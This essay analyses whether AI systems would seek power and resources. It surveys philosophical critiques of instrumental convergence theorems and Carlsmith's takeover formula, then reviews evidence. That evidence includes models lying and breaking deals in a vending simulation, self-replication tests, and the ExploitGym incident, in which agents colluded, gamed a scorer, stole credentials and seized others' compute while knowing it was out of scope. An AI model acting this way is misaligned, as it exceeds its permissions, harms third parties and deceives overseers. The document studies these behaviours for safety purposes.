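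Thorstad thinks either answer creates a problem for Turner and colleagues. If they accept the prediction, designers can remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them alike, they give up the assumption the count depends on.

The second answer seems better. An agent may well care about features of the world rather than about each state separately, as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge does when its reward depends on the items it holds. If the ten dull states share all the features that matter to the agent, they all have the same reward, and Dreamland is best one time in three, just like the single shutdown state. But the same reasoning applies to staying on. If A and B also share those features, shutdown is best half the time. How often shutdown is best therefore depends on which differences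 the agent cares about, and we can't work that out from the number of states in the model.

A defender could also accept the first answer but deny that it provides a fix. Most random reward functions would favour Dreamland, but nobody builds agents with random reward functions. A system trained to run a warehouse would have no reason to count sheep, however many ways of counting them were available. On this view, Thorstad's remedy would not remove the threat, but the defender is now relying on what the system was trained to do and can no longer appeal to what most reward functions favour.

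That is close to Thorstad's remaining challenge, which he calls *motivational inertness*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2, so it will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in another room, the agent will go to that room instead. But the original agent will still shut itself down, because it acts on its own values and not on permutations of them.

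Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these at 1 and −100, and a permutation that swapped the two values would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from one half to three quarters. But he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

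The best reply is that Turner and colleagues offer the count as a guide for someone who has no information about the reward function, not as a claim about a particular agent. They note that designers do have information and usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli suggest a possible mechanism, in which different rewards in training would plausibly give a system different internal goals. They label this speculation and point out that a trained system may not pursue the reward it was trained on.

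So the count could describe real systems if training assigned goals roughly as the permutations do. Neither side has shown how closely training resembles this. Thorstad's comparison assumes that training works at least somewhat like a decent upbringing, while the opposite worry assumes that small mistakes in training can produce very different goals. Both assumptions are about training methods, which the theorems don't model.

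### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

The theorems about reward functions also assume a particular kind of goal, a sum of rewards collected state by state. Tarsney removes this assumption. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility.

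To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, no range of utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost surely care about something. A result counts as convergence only if it holds for every distribution that meets these conditions.

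An agent then has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Let L(t) be the set of lotteries available in situation t. Tarsney considers several ways L(t) could be "wider" than L(t′), and the table shows what his first three propositions imply for each.

| Sense of power | When t gives more power than t′ | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(t′) ⊂ L(t): t offers every lottery in t′ and at least one more | Chooses t more often than not |
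| Interiority | L(t′) lies inside L(t) without touching its edge | Chooses t with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | After some relabelling of outcomes, L(t′) ⊂ L(t) | Chooses t at least half the time, sometimes exactly half |

A simple case of inclusion is a choice between a café that serves only tea and one that serves tea or coffee. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and go to the second café. The other half prefer tea, so the extra option makes no difference to them. If they pick a café at random, the second café gets three quarters of all customers.

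Interiority requires the extra options to benefit an agent whatever it wants. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and a resource would let it move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Whichever outcomes it prefers, it could make its favourite more likely and its least favourite less likely. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, this raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. If trying to get the resource carried a risk p of the worst outcome, the agent would still try whenever (1 − p) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, so it would accept any risk below about 17%.

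Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might give an agent power in this strong sense, but he says the comparison takes "quite a bit of idealization". The resource would have to help with any end at all, and getting it could not remove any lottery the agent already had. Real acquisitions usually rule something out. For example, if seizing a data centre makes an agent a target, it loses the option of a quiet existence. Real choices will therefore rarely, if ever, meet the definition exactly, though Tarsney thinks the result can still be a useful approximation.

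Permuted inclusion is easier to satisfy, because it compares the number of lotteries without requiring them to be the same ones, but it also predicts less. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other path offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second path gives more power in this sense, since swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only lottery on the first path into one of the two on the second. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it takes each path half the time. If the relabelled lotteries lie strictly inside the larger set, a further proposition shows that the agent chooses the path with more power more than half the time.

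### Why power cannot rank every choice

All these definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that, unless we know more about where the agent's goals come from, no measure can give every situation a score so that random agents always tend towards the higher-scoring one.

In his proof, an agent facing three possible outcomes chooses between two kinds of influence. It can rule one outcome out and face even odds on the other two, or raise one to a probability of 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. The better choice depends on how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

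| Agent's utilities | Rule one outcome out | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One outcome worth 1, two worth 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is content with almost anything wants protection from the one disaster, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one success. Chance could produce mostly agents of either type without breaking any of Tarsney's conditions, so no score can predict which option most agents will choose. This makes it hard to forecast which resources an AI system will seek. An observer who knows nothing about the system's goals can't tell whether it would prefer a backup site, which protects against disaster, or a larger training run, which raises the chance of a rare success.

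The difficulty shrinks as the power on offer grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser, whether easy or hard to please, could do better than that. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and it currently expects u. It would accept any risk of the worst outcome below 1 − u in exchange for absolute power. An agent that expects 0.3 would accept a risk of up to 70%, while one already close to its goal, like the theorem-prover that started with 30 units, would accept very little.

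The theory therefore predicts most about a system that has a realistic chance of controlling nearly everything and poor prospects otherwise. It predicts much less about a system in a world like the present one, where many people and institutions hold power, none can expect to get nearly all of it, and trying to get more is risky. Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power. If that is possible, even interiority no longer guarantees what an agent will do, although he suspects that a weaker tendency would remain as long as nobody knows whether the agent dislikes power or enjoys it.

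More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with any suggestion. Each person can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once. They can't all have it if they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Chips and electricity are usually closer to that second case, since a processor fully occupied with one user's job can't run another's.

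## Does it follow that a real system would take resources from people?

Chips and electricity are scarce, so an AI system that seeks more of them usually has to get them from someone who already has them. It could buy them, ask for them or take them, and the theorems don't determine which it would do. The conclusion that AI systems will take resources from people requires several steps beyond the claim that resources are useful, and different critics of the convergence thesis reject different steps.

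Thorstad's June 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes three claims. *Goal Realization*, a term from his 2024 paper on the theorems, is the claim that certain things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

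Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

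Robbing a bank goes beyond Goal Pursuit but falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad has no separate name for cases in between. An AI system could steal processor time from a company without wanting to disempower anyone. So even if a sound argument showed that few systems would try to disempower humanity, we still wouldn't know how many would steal.

Thorstad concentrates on the extreme case because he is answering an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

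1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic enough to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, roughly those that want what people want them to want, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
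5. This problem will grow until it fully disempowers humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking because, if power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power. Other critics doubt that the technology will arrive by 2070, or that every form of disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Thorstad sets those doubts aside and disputes the use of instrumental convergence to support these premises.

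### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. An agent may therefore not pursue something useful because doing so conflicts with its values, as in Thorstad's bank robbery example, or because it would take too much time or be too likely to fail.

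Some people reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right about drawbacks such as delay, which some agents may mind much more than others. But a more capable system would fail less often whatever it wanted, so greater ability probably removes part of the obstacle to acquiring resources.

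Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were drawn at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If her only options are to take a data centre or leave it alone, she is as likely to take it as to leave it.

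Biases appear when there are more options or a series of choices. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results averages many random numbers, so it is seldom the best or the worst. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. Suppose Sia has two options with certain results and a third that is a coin toss between two other results. She takes the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the others about 35% of the time, so the bias is small.

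She also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices, for the same reason that most reward functions in the theorems made staying on better than shutting down. If she is offered a different prize each day for five days, can take only one, and the values she places on them all come from the same distribution, there is a four in five chance that she waits on the first day.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that would make her choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so under the same assumption she keeps them two times in three. Philosophers dispute the extent of this bias. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

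Gallow finds no bias towards resources as such. An attempt to seize them might leave a lot to chance, because the result could depend on how people respond. A preference for more choices doesn't guarantee caution. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, a Sia who commits to a complete plan in advance is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin that way. Getting rid of people could also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

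Even where a bias makes an action more likely, the action may still be unlikely. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. He also proves that with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. With four options, this minimum is 12.5%, which would be alarming if one option were seizing the power grid, but a real agent has so many options that the minimum is close to zero and almost uninformative.

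These results depend heavily on the assumption that Sia's attitude to one world is unrelated to her attitude to a similar one. An agent that values 1,000 paperclips would normally value 1,001 about as much, and one that only wants a proof would be equally happy with it however it got the processors. But Gallow's method gives Sia a separate, arbitrary liking or dislike for each route to the same result. If the customers in Tarsney's café example also had random feelings about where they drank, as Sia would, the second café's share would fall from three quarters to two thirds.

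Gallow includes such feelings because real agents can care about how they get what they want. An agent calculating pi, for example, may prefer not to interrupt its work to gather materials. But a system trained to complete tasks may care mostly about the final result, which would make resources more attractive to it than to Sia.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but thinks it reasonable to expect that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Training could reduce the danger if it reliably instils a dislike of theft, because real systems would then take less than random ones. It could also increase the danger, since systems trained to finish long, expensive projects would have more use for resources than an agent with arbitrary desires. Tarsney says that he hasn't argued that real systems' goals are close to random,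 and that these systems might turn out to be predictably averse to seeking power. Researchers could test this by giving trained systems tasks that would go better with more compute and seeing which systems try to get it.

### Useful compared with what?

Gallow finds it plausible that at least some things on Bostrom's list would be valuable to have. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions whether trying to get extreme amounts of resources would serve most goals. He begins with what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. The definition that seems natural, that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would, fails in some cases. If a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

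Sharadin's solution is to compare every action with a specific alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

P(success, given A) > P(success, given B)

For almost any goal, getting an extreme amount of resources is better than getting none. This isn't very worrying, because an agent will rarely have to choose between only those two. Sharadin compares the agent to a man who has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but who is dangerous only if those are his only options. He suggests that a guaranteed basic income for AI systems would keep them from having to choose between an extreme amount of resources and none.

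A preference for extreme over moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals give no reason for it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now does as well with a dollar as with a million. Sharadin also thinks any dangerous reasons that do exist are probably very weak. He argues that Bostrom's argument also fails on the main rival account of what it means to promote a goal, which says that an action does so by bringing the world closer to matching the goal.

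The gum example works because the goal is small and immediate. A system whose task is to keep every shop in a country supplied with gum for fifty years could use millions. Sharadin would answer that nobody has shown that most goals are like this, and that anyone who appeals to likely goals can no longer claim to know nothing about them. That is a fair criticism of an argument that assumes ignorance about goals, but forecasters can treat what companies ask their systems to do, and over what period, as evidence of how much those systems could use.

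Acquiring a moderate amount of resources can also deprive someone of them. If a system needs forty extra servers for a weekend and takes them from a hospital, the hospital loses those servers even though the amount isn't extreme. Sharadin's argument makes unlimited acquisition less plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a system would take the little it needs.

### Three meanings of power

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "power". Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings:

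- *Resource control* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to people, such as money, oxygen or lithium, and to direct what other agents do.
- *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change. A traveller who can afford a taxi when the bus breaks down has more of it than one who can't.
- *Goal-agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve many different goals, from the point of view of an observer who doesn't know which one the agent has.

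An agent can have a lot of one kind and little of another. The US president controls enormous resources, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing suppose that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming president.

They expect an AI system with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power, because planning ahead is largely preparing for things to go wrong. The theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney are about something closer to goal-agnostic power. Neither argument establishes that a system would seek resource control, which matters most to people.

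For example, a system that calculates pi needs a reliable supply of chips. It could seize the chip factories, but Levinstein and Rushing suggest that it might do better to maintain a healthy economy, which would keep producing chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. The same concern for reliability could lead the system to seize resources if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large quantities of a material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing therefore think we can't say much about resource control without knowing the system's goal and abilities. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, though this is a personal estimate rather than a calculated one.

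If a system in an experiment made backups or secured a second source of electricity, that would therefore be evidence that it seeks robustness. To learn whether it seeks control in ways that leave people worse off, researchers would also have to check whether it paid for these things, had permission, or left someone else without them.

### When taking pays

Since his report, Carlsmith has broken the decision down further. He mainly discusses world takeover, but he says the same analysis applies to milder cases, including the pursuit of resources. The system has to make plans that drive its behaviour, and it has to consider a plan of this kind. A person sent to fetch coffee doesn't usually consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it. The system also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead that the plan has time to work.

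If those conditions hold, Carlsmith thinks the choice depends on how satisfied the system would be with its best harmless option, how much it would value success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. We can put this into a formula by calling these B, S, M, p and F, where B, S and F are the values of the harmless option, success and failure, and M is the system's dislike of the means. A system that maximises expected value tries to take the resources when

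p × (S − M) + (1 − p) × F > B

The table uses invented numbers, with success worth 100 and failure worth 0.

| Value of the best harmless option | Dislike of the means | When the system tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | Chance of success above 80% |
| 80 | 10 | Chance of success above 89% |
| 80 | 20 | Never |
| 30 | 0 | Chance of success above 30% |
| 30 | 20 | Chance of success above 37.5% |

A dislike of theft worth 20 points is enough to deter a system that already does well by cooperating, but it makes only a small difference to one that gets little from cooperation. Training a system to dislike theft and giving it a good legitimate alternative therefore work better together than either does alone.

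Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for danger rely heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence could take over easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore what would happen if it failed. If there are many ways to take over, it can probably find one that avoids what it dislikes. For example, a system that refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements. When success is uncertain and there are few ways to take over, the system's likes and dislikes matter much more, and a modest aversion to lying or hacking might be enough to stop it from trying.

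This analysis gives a different result for small thefts. Using another team's idle servers may be easy, whereas taking over the world is very hard. The likely punishment is mild, and the system may not classify it as theft, so M could be close to zero. The gain is also small, but the deterrents are weak enough that a system that would never attempt a takeover might still take someone else's compute. Experimenters could test this by changing one factor at a time, such as how easy it is to get permission or the chance of being caught, and checking whether the amount the system takes changes as the formula predicts.

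### How bad would its goals have to be?

Thorstad thinks Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require severe misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, because humans don't want it to have that goal, but it isn't dangerous. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, the system can come to value an achievable amount of success at its own goal more than avoiding that harm.

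A much smaller error in training can be enough to cause a smaller theft when the reasons for and against it are nearly balanced. The theorem-prover that disliked taking compute without permission decided against it by only 3 percentage points, so it would have tried to take the compute if training had left that dislike 4 points weaker.

Thorstad discusses several ways severe misalignment might arise. One is that designers might reward the wrong thing. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. In a real case, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another is that a system might learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. An agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests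 when keys were plentiful.

Thorstad accepts that some errors like these will occur undetected, but he doubts that they will become catastrophic. He says that the known cases are far less severe than a catastrophe and that many involve very simple systems. Following Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, he also argues that language models are less likely to exploit a badly stated goal because learning from text on nearly every subject has given them moral understanding. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, replying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

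This is good evidence against the fear that a machine would take an instruction literally because it couldn't tell what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people wouldn't help itself by announcing its plans. A well-meaning system and a hostile one would both refuse to spread tumours when asked, so we can't tell from the refusal which kind we have. This is a problem even if GPT-4o has no such plans, because Thorstad uses its answer to draw conclusions about much more capable systems.

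The question was also easy, because it named an atrocity and required only an opinion. An agent in the middle of a long task might instead find a reserved server idle while its own job is running late, and nobody would ask it whether using the server was wrong. A system can also understand a moral rule without giving it much weight, as people often do. Researchers would learn more by giving a system real tools and a reason to take something, then observing what it does when it has no sign that anyone is watching. They could also look for its goals inside the model, although Thorstad says current systems are still hard to interpret.

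The lack of catastrophic examples is not very reassuring either. The agent that hoarded keys operated in a simple game where it couldn't do anything worse. Its behaviour shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how much harm a more capable system would do in pursuit of one.

A system might also want power but not want it enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. That makes extinction less likely, but states have often taken land from neighbours they didn't destroy.

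Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances could matter if there were many systems. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.1% chance of being severely misaligned, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. Real systems are often copies of the same model, so they would tend to share faults. This makes it more likely that none is severely misaligned, but if one is, many probably are.

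Someone who relies on this reply needs evidence that training sometimes produces severely misaligned systems and that developers fail to notice the misalignment before release. They also need a reason to think such a system could overcome the people, and perhaps the other AI systems, that would try to stop it. They no longer have to show that most possible goals lead to catastrophe.

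## Do current AI systems acquire resources without being asked?

Current AI systems sometimes acquire resources without being asked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used other people's login credentials and took over a computing environment that a stranger had rented, although nobody had told them to do either. An agent in training on Alibaba Cloud's servers used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Much of the other evidence comes from tests in which someone tells a system to make money or buy computing power, so it doesn't show whether systems would do these things unasked.

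Researchers distinguish *capability*, what a system can do when told to, from *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. An agent that earns money on request has the capability. If it takes a server nobody offered it in order to do its task better, it is treating a resource as an instrumental goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Gathering resources that no task called for would be evidence of a goal that doesn't come from the user's request.

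### Earning money and buying compute when told to

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, gives models a small business to run and measures how much money they end up with. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, in which an agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to order stock, set prices, pay daily fees and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model runs the simulation five times, and its score is the average.

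In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls the same figure a profit, but a balance can include starting money, so the profit may have been smaller.

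GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Retail Systems reports that Claude Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers.

The money the model made isn't evidence of whether it would seek resources unasked, because making money was its assignment. Its lies to suppliers are more informative, since a business can make a profit without them. They are evidence about which means the model will use, a factor that appeared earlier in Carlsmith's analysis as the system's dislike of what it would have to do. But they are hard to interpret. A model that recognises the shop as a simulation might treat deception as part of the game, as poker players treat bluffing. Competition law also forbids price-fixing in most countries, so it is odd to count breaking a price-fixing agreement as the main offence.

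Buying compute is closer to what the convergence thesis is about. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do it in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks make on new customers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

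Models did best at obtaining money and compute. They did worse at getting a copy of themselves running on the new machine and keeping their access to it. A real attempt would require completing all these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, and weaker results on the later steps would lower this further. AISI also made the tasks simpler than their real counterparts, and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But its figures stop in summer 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

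An agent may not need any of these skills if its owner gives it a payment account. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let the system carry out transactions, such as transfers and trades, rather than only read data. As more agents get this access, what they acquire depends less on their capability and more on their propensity to seek resources.

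### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents taking things without being asked began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program by exploiting one specified weakness, then retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. The instructions stated that the agent should use only that weakness and would fail if it used another approach.

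Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

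The agents downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face and gained access to private database records and code repositories. They used other people's login credentials. They also took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal and gained administrator rights over a software repository inside OpenAI. Their original instructions did not suggest any of these actions.

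The agents acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer, the program that would mark their work. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many of the agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out the flags anyway, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked.

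METR could investigate the agents' motives because it had their *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes as it works towards its next action. It used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the largest number joined. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
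| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The METR team had no time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers matter less than the order. When the AI system picked a single main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

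### Was it resource acquisition?

The incident can fairly be described as an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test, but along the way the agents also took working logins and administrator rights. These count as resources if a resource is anything usable for many goals. Information about the test's scorer hardly does, because it only helps an agent pass that one test.

The clearest example is the rented environment, which was someone else's compute. The agents could already reach the internet, but they took over this machine because it was generally useful and gave them more flexible access. They used it for research and later as a base for the attack. Two thirds of the agents in the table expressed an interest in infrastructure or credentials that went beyond any particular clue about the scorer.

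Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One of its main coordinators reasoned that Hugging Face's records might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed, and that finding it could help the other agents. An agent might get money for a similar reason, before it knows what it will need to buy. But an agent with a goal has less reason to keep looking once the search seems useless, and one agent may have stopped for this reason. It had organised much of the earlier work, and it asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own target. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, although METR notes that its run may simply have ended around then.

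Each agent had a limited budget for its own run, so agents also got help from one another. The agent that started the main message board passed its work to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. Waser argued that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. That held among these agents, but they cooperated with each other to take things from Hugging Face.

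Some of this cooperation involved self-sacrifice, which a simple version of the thesis wouldn't predict. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but several of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many of them believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little reason to keep running. One wrote that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. That fits the theory well, since self-preservation is only useful to an agent that could still achieve something. The agents' willingness to help others fits less well. METR noticed agents sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and it did not notice any leaving the useful work to others to concentrate on their own.

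### Why the agents didn't stop

In Carlsmith's analysis, an agent that cares only about passing an impossible test has nothing to lose by cheating, because it will fail if it follows the rules and also if it gets caught. Even if cheating is very unlikely to work, only a dislike of cheating that outweighs the value of passing can stop the agent.

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One acknowledged that it was exceeding its scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". However, one agent recognised the attack as malicious and kept out of it. Another gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, though it continued to use stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to send an email from the captured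 environment to the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none tried to.

The agents were clearly *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. This is compatible with the convergence thesis. Reward hacking describes the agents' goal, a passing score, while the thesis is about what they would find useful in pursuing it. Calling the behavior reward hacking doesn't by itself explain why agents pursuing a score ended up with control of a stranger's computer.

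The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The objection would be stronger if the agents had thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of the test. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often knew the behaviour was unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that the test required hacking Hugging Face.

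Obedience explains more. Once an agent had found the message board, it received requests and assignments that it may have taken as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent and never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Because nearly all of the 700 attackers were copies of two models reading the same messages, their participation is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

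The 1,200 agents on the board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The others may have behaved badly too. METR studied only agents that had used the message board, but a sample of other traffic through the same system suggested that most of it also came from agents cheating on hacking tasks.

The investigation has other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that its three researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI removed some details before publication. The researchers also did not study how training produced the behaviour. But agents had been setting up similar message boards during training since May, so the July attack was not an isolated event.

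### When a shortcut tempts an agent

An incident can't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) investigates that question with an experiment that gives agents tools and a task in realistic working environments where breaking a rule would help them finish. The prompts do little to encourage the violation. This is close to the test needed in the dispute over Thorstad's GPT-4o conversation, in which a system has real opportunities to act and nobody asks for its moral opinion.

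Violations were rare overall and concentrated in certain conditions. Making the shortcut more useful, or making the task impossible without it, increased violations more than raising the stakes did. Telling the agent that its existence was at risk also had less effect than making the shortcut more useful. The experiment produced no direct evidence that agents were planning coherently against their users.

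These results help explain the Hugging Face incident. ExploitGym had unintentionally given a large share of its agents tasks that couldn't succeed within the rules, which is the condition that raises violations most. The results also favour the instrumental explanation over role-play. A model acting out stories about rogue machines would presumably respond strongly to a dramatic prompt about its own survival. These agents responded to how well breaking the rules worked, as we would expect if that was why they broke them.

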